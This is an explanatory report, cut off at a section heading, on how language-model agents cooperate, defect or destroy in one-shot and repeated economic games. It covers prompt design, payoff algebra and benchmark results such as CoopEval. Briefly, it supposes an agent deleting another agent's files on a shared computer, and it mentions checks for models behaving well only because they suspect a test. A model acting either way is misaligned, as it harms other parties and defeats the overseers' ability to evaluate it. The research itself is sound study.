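# How AI agents treat counterparties they meet only once: cooperation, defection and destruction

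## What changes when two agents meet only once

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) chooses actions, such as moves in a game, offers in a negotiation or commands on a computer. Developers are starting to let these agents buy, sell and bargain for people. A counterparty is the person or agent on the other side of an interaction. In a market, the counterparty is often a stranger the agent will not deal with again.

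Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models this situation as a one-shot game. The players play once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round. A selfish player then does best by exploiting the other side. Whether language-model agents act this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers test it.

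### How researchers put a game to a language model

In older simulations, a programmer wrote each player's decision rule in advance. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations that replace this rule with a language model. The program sends the model a prompt describing the situation and uses the answer as the player's move.

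Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a fairly typical prompt in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation between models. They tell the model that it is playing a decision-making game with another player, that its objective is to maximise its total points, and that both players choose at the same time between actions A0 and A1. Then they list the points for each of the four outcomes. The model replies with a percentage for each action, and the program draws the move from those percentages because models are poor at producing random moves themselves. The neutral labels are meant to stop a model from reciting what it has read about a famous game, but they don't always do so. In one reply printed in the paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the points alone.

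Other teams word the task differently. Brookins and DeBacker, whose prompt Lu and colleagues reproduce, asked GPT-3.5 to "pretend that you are a human in this single-shot game", which tests the model's idea of a human at least as much as its own conduct. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, call the actions L and R and ask for a single character with no explanation. Their basic prompt defines the reward as total points but does not tell the model to maximise it. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected in a repeated game where they had largely cooperated before. The CoopEval prompt contains an instruction of this kind. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can play to win, but a model that exploits its counterparty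 under such a prompt may only be following instructions.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

Two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. An agent defects when it takes the action that benefits itself at the expense of the joint result. The payoffs below come from the CoopEval prompt, with A's points first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
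| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one more point whatever B does, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each want the most points for themselves both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

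Randomising doesn't help. Write p for the probability that A cooperates and q for the probability that B does. A's expected payoff is

p · 2q + (1 − p)(3q + 1 − q) = 2q + 1 − p.

The 2q is what A gains from B's cooperation, and the p is what A loses by cooperating. A controls only p, so A does best by setting it to zero. Gemini 3 Flash did the same algebra in its reply and assigned cooperation a probability of 0%. The formula also shows, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2.

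Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. A game is a social dilemma when each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

The dominance argument treats B's choice as fixed while A decides. This assumption is harder to justify when A and B are copies of one model reading nearly the same prompt. Suppose B's move matches A's with probability s. If A treats its choice as evidence about B's, it expects 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s from defecting, so cooperation is better when s exceeds 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. Some argue that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so the dominance argument holds however similar the agents are. Others argue that an agent should act on the correlation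 whatever its cause.

Some models cooperate more when they are told the other player is similar to them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for the other player's similarity, from 0% to 100%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma models jumped to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, Gemini and Grok models reached it more gradually, and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. The score was an abstract signal, not the probability that both players would make the same move, so the jump's closeness to 3/4 may be a coincidence.

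### When there may be another round

If another round follows each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, agents can use direct reciprocity. They cooperate with a partner because the same partner can return the favour or retaliate later. The simplest strategy of this kind, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other agent defects, then always defect.

Suppose B plays grim trigger. If A cooperates throughout, A expects

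2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it gets 3 once. From then on B defects, A's best reply is to defect too, and A gets 1 in every later round that takes place:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds up when the first sum is at least as large as the second:

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains A one point today and loses it one point in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which equals one when δ = 1/2. With δ = 0.8, the value in CoopEval's main experiments, steady cooperation is worth 10 points and defecting at once is worth 7. With δ = 0, the game is one-shot, and cooperating is worth 2 points against 3 for defecting.

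Pal and colleagues tested whether models respond to δ by varying the chance that play would stop after each round from 1% to 50%. Their payoffs differ (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 0 for its victim, 1 for mutual defection), but the same calculation again gives a threshold of 1/2. As stopping became more likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the opening round, and GPT-5 became less willing to resume cooperation after a defection. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change how they played.

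When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models cooperated to the end. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. In theory, two selfish players who know which round is last should never cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. If both foresee that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The four models that cooperated throughout were probably not doing so only to get cooperation in return, because defecting in round ten gives a higher score whatever the partner does.

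A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Suppose B always defects, whatever A does. A then loses a point each time it cooperates and doesn't change what B does later, so A should always defect too. B has no reason to change if A always defects. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium at any δ, as Tewolde and colleagues note of their own theorem. When δ is high, cooperation is also an equilibrium, but which one two agents reach depends on what each expects of the other, so even perfectly competent agents can go on defecting forever.

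Outsiders can also retaliate. In indirect reciprocity, an agent cooperates because third parties will learn what it did and treat it accordingly. If every future partner sees A's record and defects against anyone who cheated a cooperator, A loses the same point per round as before, even though it never meets B again. This requires more information than direct retaliation, because a third agent, C, who sees only that A defected last time can't tell whether A cheated an honest partner or punished a cheater. C also needs the record of A's partner, and perhaps of that partner's partner. Tewolde and colleagues rely on this longer record for the stronger version of their proof that reputation can sustain cooperation. Repetition and reputation are both cooperation mechanisms, which are additions to a game that can make cooperation the better choice for selfish players. Mediators and binding contracts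 are others.

### Three related games

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. In CoopEval's version, three players have 1 point each and the multiplier is 1.5. A player who contributes a point gets only half a point back from it, but all three finish with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if no one does.

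In a trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the money grows on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. If they play only once, a selfish trustee keeps everything, and an investor who expects this sends nothing.

In a donor game, one player decides whether to give up some of its payoff so that another player gains a larger amount, and the recipient makes no choice. The prisoner's dilemma above amounts to two donor games played at once, in each of which the donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 2.

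### Withholding, taking and destroying

Reports on these experiments often put every unfriendly act under "defection" or "selfishness". At least three different things end up there.

A donor who keeps the point withholds help, and the recipient misses out on a benefit of 2 but loses nothing it already had. An agent that takes from another player gains what that player loses. Destruction means reducing another's payoff or work without taking it for oneself, and the destroyer often loses something too. On a shared computer, an agent might decline to help with another agent's job, use up the storage set aside for that job, or delete the other agent's files.

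People treat withholding money as different in kind from taking it. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment by List in which people behaved less generously once they could take money as well as give it. Giving nothing is the meanest option when players can only give, but it looks like restraint when they could have taken money instead. A test that offers only giving also can't distinguish a model that keeps its own money from one that would have taken the other player's if it could.

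Destruction needs a different explanation from cooperation and defection. A purely selfish player will withhold, and will take if it can, but in a one-shot game it will never pay just to make someone else poorer. An agent that does so may want to finish ahead, be hostile towards the other side's group, have misread an instruction, or have a task that the other party's work obstructs. The prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish these causes from selfishness, because defecting always raises one's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, so greedy and spiteful agents both defect. Money-burning games, in which a player can pay to cut another's payoff, can distinguish greed from spite.

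### What "a single encounter" can mean

The phrase covers three set-ups with different incentives.

In a single move, play ends after one choice and nobody else hears of it. The dominance argument applies here without amendment.

When two agents may meet again, their first round has the same two actions and four payoffs as a one-shot game, but cooperating can be a selfish player's best choice. Pal and colleagues told their models that the interaction lasted "several rounds". GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 each cooperated in all 50 trials of the opening round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41. These high rates of cooperation with a stranger are therefore very weak evidence of how the models would play a one-shot game.

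When an agent meets a new partner each time and no records pass between partners, its incentives in each meeting are the same as in a single-move game. If records do pass, later partners can reward or punish the agent for how it treated earlier ones (indirect reciprocity), and the relevant continuation probability is the chance that the agent will have another partner at all. An agent that remembers being exploited by its last partner may also treat the next one worse, even though the new partner had no part in it.

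Much real trade probably falls under this last heading. An agent that books a hotel room may never meet that seller again, but the platform may keep reviews, and the seller may meet thousands of other buyers running on the same model.

### What a game score can show about a deployed agent

How often a model cooperates depends on both the model and the prompt. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents prisoner's dilemmas as realistic high-stakes stories. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Across 15 models, each playing a copy of itself, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases, with rates ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When given only the payoffs, without the stories, models chose the equilibrium action, defection, about 91% of the time on average.

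The layout of a prompt can matter as much as the story in it, even though layout doesn't change what the choice is about. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave both players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same persona, a strategic player out to maximise its payoff, and varied only the formatting. With GPT-5.2, presenting the persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, around 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and around 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

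Humans respond to framing as well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Liberman and colleagues in which people cooperated significantly more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game". But players can plausibly infer from those names what others will do, which they cannot do from a bullet point.

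Telling an agent to be selfish does not guarantee that it will act selfishly. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, sell hotel packages to simulated buyers. It earned an average profit of 57.5 as a "self-interested" seller, but only 33.8 with a prompt that pressed harder for profit. The comparison covers just three buyer profiles with two runs each, and both authors work for a company, Blossom AI, so the result is a reason for caution rather than firm evidence.

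A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of their models for signs of this suspicion, and it found them in 0.34% of samples. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check catches only suspicions that a model writes down.

Game scores are more reliable as comparisons than as forecasts. If researchers hold the prompt fixed and change one thing, such as the chance of another round or the label on the counterparty, a shift in behaviour is evidence that the model responds to that thing. The evidence is stronger if the shift also appears with other wordings and other models. A reply that derives the dominance argument shows that the model can work out the incentive to exploit. Neither result predicts how often a deployed agent will deal fairly with a stranger, and nor does a figure like 47%, because a deployed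 agent has an owner's instructions, many more than two possible actions and usually no table of payoffs.

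## Single-shot games with and without reasoning

*Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people in laboratory experiments. The paper's replication files date the runs to June 2023, so the result doesn't describe current models.

Lu and colleagues report a cooperation rate of 65.4% for GPT-3.5 and say that about 28% of its replies contained no clear choice. If the 65.4% covers only the clear replies, the model cooperated in about 47% of all replies, which is much closer to the human figure. The prompt also told the model not to explain its reasoning, so it had to choose without writing anything out first.

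*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) takes its human average of 37% cooperation from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Mengel found that cooperation in one-shot games varied with the payoffs, and that the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explained the variation. The 37% therefore averages over games in which cooperating is more or less risky. It would be fairer to compare a model with people who played for the same payoffs.

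### Asking one model to deliberate

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this kind of generosity lasts once a model deliberates. Their title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who decided slowly. Later studies of people have given mixed results.

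Experiment 1 used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the four. If k of the other players contribute, a player gets 50(k + 1) points by contributing and 100 + 50k by keeping, so keeping always earns 50 points more. All four finish with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

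The prompt, which Li and Shirado print in full, doesn't tell GPT-4o to maximise its points, or that the game lasts only one round. It describes "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" as uncertain, which the experimenters intended to guard against end-of-game effects. A selfish player could therefore justify contributing if it thought another round with the same group fairly likely and expected the other three players to play grim trigger. Contributing is then worth 200/(1 − δ) and keeping now is worth 250 + 100δ/(1 − δ), so contributing is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/3.

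GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered straight away. Li and Shirado then used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, making it write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing and asking again whenever it wrote the wrong number. The contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. In one five-step reply, GPT-4o clarified the objective, went through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, and compared them. It ended by accounting for uncertainty and maximising self-interest, though nobody had given it the latter aim.

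In another condition, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Contributions fell by 57.7%, to roughly 41% if the starting rate was again 96%. This is weaker evidence than the chain-of-thought result, where GPT-4o had no earlier answer to revise. When nearly every first answer is "contribute", nearly every change of answer lowers the contribution rate, and GPT-4o may have taken the request to answer again as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Having GPT-4o reconsider a first answer of "keep" would have been a useful control.

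### Five pairs of models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. In Experiment 2, Li and Shirado compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five developers in six games, with 100 trials for each model in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who would receive double. The payoffs are 100 times those in the CoopEval table, so keeping the points is the dominant strategy for the same reason. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who had none.

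Three further games measured punishment. In the ultimatum game, a partner proposes how to split 100 points and the model names the smallest offer it will accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given a partner 50 points and got nothing back, and it can spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can spend 6 points to take 30 from a player who took from someone else. A selfish player with no later rounds to consider would accept any positive offer and never spend points on punishment.

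Each cell below shows the model's result without reasoning before the arrow and with reasoning after it. The dictator and ultimatum columns show average points out of 100, and the other columns show the number of trials out of 100.

| Models | Dictator, points given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Ultimatum, smallest offer accepted | Second-party, punished | Third-party, punished |
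|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

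Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all fifteen comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen3-30B went from cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma to cooperating in none, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed. Models can also defect without a reasoning mode, as DeepSeek V3 did in 97 of 100 trials.

Reasoning affects punishment less consistently. Every reasoning model punished less in the second-party game, but DeepSeek R1 and Claude with thinking on demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game and punished slightly more as third parties. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from both helping and punishing rather than turning against its partners. That seems right for o1, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek R1.

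### Mixed groups over ten rounds

In Experiment 3, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in all five possible mixes, and had each group play the public goods game for ten rounds. They ran each mix 100 times. Players learned what the others had done and earned, but not how many rounds they would play.

All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to leave out the starting endowments. Each contribution raises the group's total by 100 points, so forty contributions over ten rounds would add 4,000. If so, GPT-4o players contributed about 98% of the time and o1 players about 19%, which matches the rate of around 20% that Li and Shirado report for o1 groups.

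In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, particularly in the early rounds, because a player who keeps its points finishes the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes them. This advantage shrank as GPT-4o stopped contributing. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. Groups with two of each model started at a contribution rate of 57.5% and ended below 50%.

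So o1 did well against its partners but badly overall. From the second round on, it also had direct evidence that the game was continuing, but groups of o1 still stayed near 20%. This need not be a reasoning mistake, since mutual defection is an equilibrium however long a game lasts, but o1 failed to reach the better equilibrium. Some other reasoning models start out cooperating, as GPT-5 did in the repeated games of Pal and colleagues.

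### Does deliberation lead to the dominant move?

Li and Shirado tentatively suggest that chat models are generous by default because developers train them on human feedback that favours considerate behaviour. They trace reasoning techniques to work on beating people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that models trained with these techniques may therefore compete even in games where everyone can gain. The explanation for generosity is plausible, but the one for reasoning models is weak, because much of their training is on mathematics and code, which involve no opponent. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost unaffected.

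Reasoning seems to change how much weight a model puts on its own points, in addition to any help it gives with comparing payoffs. It may help a model notice that defecting always earns more, but that is a reason to defect only for a model that already aims to maximise its own points. The dictator game helps separate these two effects because it takes no deliberation to see that each point given away is a point lost. Reasoning still reduced giving in all five pairs.

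Some results don't fit an agent that only maximises its own points. DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, yet it gave up points to punish a stranger's mistreatment in all 100 third-party trials. When Li and Shirado raised the starting endowment, o1 contributed somewhat more, although keeping everything is the dominant move at any endowment.

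A model that reasons may also recognise a textbook problem and repeat the textbook answer, as Gemini 3 Flash may have done in CoopEval. Li and Shirado describe the games in close to their standard form, so their data can't rule this out. Affonso puts typical human giving in the dictator game at 20% to 30%, and three of the five reasoning models averaged 28, 30 and 32 points, while most of their non-reasoning counterparts split the money almost evenly. The three models may have been reproducing what people do in the experiment, though this is speculative. Recognition would be fairly easy to test in the public goods game. If the multiplier rose from 2 to 5, each contributed point would return 1.25 points to the contributor, so a model that was calculating would contribute, while one reciting the usual lesson about free-riding would not.

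Li and Shirado used the same prompts for both models in each pair, so wording alone can't explain the difference between them, but it could have inflated the non-reasoning models' cooperation rates. "Option A" was always the cooperative or punishing choice, and in the cooperation games its description began with "Give" or "Contribute". Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of the 400 trials that offered two options, as a model that preferred the first option would. GPT-4o can't have had this preference, since it chose Option A in only 13 of 100 second-party trials. When Affonso used neutral letters and randomised their order, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 12.8% of opening rounds. The games also differ in other ways, but Affonso's opening rounds were followed by nine more, which should if anything have encouraged cooperation. Much of the apparent collapse in Gemini's cooperation under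 reasoning may therefore come from the reasoning model no longer favouring Option A.

Li and Shirado assume, but do not know, that GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI released seven months apart, share most of their training. Experiment 1 doesn't need this assumption because it used GPT-4o throughout. Neither do the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, where the experimenters switched thinking on and off in a single model. Qwen3-30B's fall from 100 to 0 is the best evidence in the paper that reasoning can cause defection, though Claude's fall from 100 to only 96 under the same prompt is the best evidence that it doesn't have to.

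### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves, and programs with fixed strategies such as always defecting. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number. This is repeated play with a known end, so the cooperation rates are not directly comparable with the one-shot figures above.

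The data include three comparisons between models with and without a thinking mode, and none reproduces the large drops in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek R1, the thinking model, cooperated more than DeepSeek V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%). This may be because the game lasted ten rounds, which gives a model that thinks ahead a reason to cooperate early. The standard models may also have been deliberating. Affonso collected visible reasoning text from them before they chose, so the contrast with the thinking models was probably smaller than it appears.

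The main finding is that models resemble each other in competitive and coordination games but differ widely in cooperation. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold divergence, but the ratio exaggerates the difference because the lowest rate is so close to zero. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is a fairer measure. Affonso reports it as 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth (games that reward thinking several steps ahead). For cooperation, it is about 0.5, calculated from the paper's list of rates. Models therefore do vary more in cooperation, though their strategic depth scores still ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

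Cooperation also changed between generations, falling in some model families and rising in others. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Neither trend holds for all of a company's models. GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4%, more than twice the rate of GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated at 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often, but the paper's own rates imply that defection would roughly double, from about 50% to 94%.

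Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, generation or reasoning ability. The evidence is descriptive and covers only one to eight models per developer, and OpenAI's and Google's ranges overlap almost completely. Anthropic stands out because its four larger models all have cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. But those four played only fixed strategies, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also played other language models, many of which defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected, compared with 68.5% and 5.1% for Haiku. Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds counted and Haiku's in about 50%. By a rough calculation, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time against opponents as cooperative as Opus's, compared with 68% for Opus. The difference in opponents therefore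 explains nearly half of the gap between the two models. More cooperative opponents would have made little difference to GPT-5 Nano's rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

The last of ten announced rounds is the closest thing in these data to a single encounter, because nobody can retaliate afterwards, though the players have already played nine rounds together. In that round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.2%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero, and GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. An agent's cooperation in earlier rounds is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in the last one.

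Researchers at King's College London and Oxford also found clear differences between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in seven tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. Models differed widely in Cobben and colleagues' one-shot stories too. But newer models almost always defect in CoopEval's one-shot games, where the prompt tells them to maximise their points. These findings are compatible if most models can work out the dominant move and differ mainly in the goals they pursue when they aren't given one.

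## The CoopEval benchmark of repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The near-universal defection in CoopEval's one-shot games is the benchmark's baseline. Tewolde and colleagues, who presented CoopEval at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, wanted to find out which changes to a game get the same models, with the same selfish goal, to cooperate. Earlier experiments had tested one mechanism at a time in one or two games, so their results were hard to compare. CoopEval tests repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models and games.

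Agents that meet only once can't use repetition, which needs another meeting, and they can use reputation only if they have later partners who can see their record. They can use a contract or a mediator within a single encounter, as long as a third party carries out the contract or acts as the mediator.

### Six models and four dilemmas

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played every possible match-up three times, including games against copies of themselves, except in the reputation games, where partners change every round. Each model made 8,586 decisions, more than 50,000 in total. Every prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's own total points.

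Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game with the payoffs given earlier. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both charge 5, they earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by dropping to 4. The other seller would then do best by charging 3, and the undercutting continues down to 2, the only equilibrium.

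In CoopEval's trust game, both players choose at the same time. The investor has already handed over 1 point and decides whether to add 4 more. The trustee's business quadruples whatever it receives, and the trustee decides whether to split the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor adds the 4 points and the trustee splits the proceeds, and both get 4 if the investor adds nothing and the trustee keeps the proceeds.

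In the repeated games, the continuation probability was 0.8 and the prompt described the last three rounds. A model kept the same partner with repetition, while with reputation it met a randomly chosen partner each round and saw that partner's recent games. A second version of reputation also showed the recent games of the partner's past partners, and of their partners. Tewolde and colleagues always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance that play would have reached it, which avoids the noise of ending games at random.

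To compare games with different payoffs, they rescaled the results:

score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

A score of 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an average of 1.77 points gives a score of 0.77, which is also the share of moves that were cooperative. The score measures the players' joint gain, not how they divide it. In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the investor puts in the 4 points, so the group's average is the same whether the trustee repays the investor or keeps everything.

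### A contract that makes cooperation dominant

A contract in CoopEval sets how many points a model gives up or receives for each action it might take. Each model proposes one contract, then approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, but it takes effect only if every model signs it.

Suppose the contract for the prisoner's dilemma makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. If both defect, the payments cancel, so only a lone defector ends up paying. The payoffs become:

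| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. Cooperation has become the strictly dominant action.

A smaller payment would also have worked. Let t be the payment, and let p and q again be the probabilities that A and B cooperate. A receives t when it cooperates and B defects, and pays t when it defects and B cooperates, so the contract adds t(p − q) to A's expected payoff. The earlier formula, 2q + 1 − p, becomes

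1 + (t − 1)p + (2 − t)q.

Cooperating is dominant for any t above 1, because defecting originally gained A only 1. At t = 2 the last term disappears and A's payoff is 1 + p, which doesn't depend on B. This happens because one player's cooperation is worth exactly 2 to the other, so a defector pays for all of the benefit it withholds. This is useful to an agent facing a stranger, because it no longer needs to predict what the stranger will do.

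If t is larger than 2, A does better when B defects, because A collects the payment. A model can therefore score above 1 under a contract if it signs with partners who then defect.

Player A also has a reason to sign if it expects both players to cooperate under the contract and defect without it. Signing then raises A's payoff from 1 to 2 if B signs, and changes nothing if B refuses.

### A mediator that makes delegating safe

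A mediator publishes a plan, and players may delegate their move to it. In CoopEval, the plan sets one action for each possible number of delegating players, and models propose and vote on mediators as they do on contracts. Consider a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A's payoffs are:

| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
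|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For A, delegating does as well as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and better if B delegates. It does better than cooperating whatever B does. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another choice and is sometimes better. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if A is sure that B will defect, A has no reason to prefer delegating to defecting. But A risks nothing by delegating, and the players don't transfer points to each other, so a mediator can work where side payments are impossible.

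The mediator's plan has to protect a player who delegates alone. A sample prompt in the paper includes a mediator that plays A0, the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma, whether one player delegates or both do. Delegating to this mediator is the same as cooperating, so the other player still does best by defecting, and the players face the original dilemma again.

Most models avoided this mistake in the simpler games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, mutual delegation was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22% lower in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-4o and one other model often proposed plans that failed. Contracts did better in the public goods game, where 94% of proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant. The vote selects one proposal for everybody, so not every proposal has to be good.

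### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any outcome of a game that every player strictly prefers to a particular Nash equilibrium of that game. With contracts or a mediator, players can get the payoffs of that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the continuation probability is high enough, they can also do so through repetition or through reputation with the deeper histories.

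A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play would never reach. This rules out bluffs, because a player who threatens to punish must find punishing worthwhile when the time comes. The proofs all adapt grim trigger, with everyone playing for the better outcome but returning to the old equilibrium if someone deviates or the wrong contract or mediator wins the vote. The paper proves only the weaker Nash version, in which threats may be bluffs, for reputation without the deeper histories and for any history cut off after a fixed number of rounds, as in the experiments.

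The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Refusing every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium if everyone does it.

The strength of the incentive also doesn't predict how well models do. With a three-round history and δ = 0.8, a player who defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in each of at least three later rounds, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who undercuts also gains 1 point but loses 3 points in each later round, or about 5.9 in total. In the trust game, a trustee who keeps everything gains 10 points and loses about 11.7. Cooperation should therefore be easiest to sustain in the traveler's dilemma and hardest in the trust game, but the models scored 0.36 in the first and 0.89 in the second.

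### How the mechanisms scored

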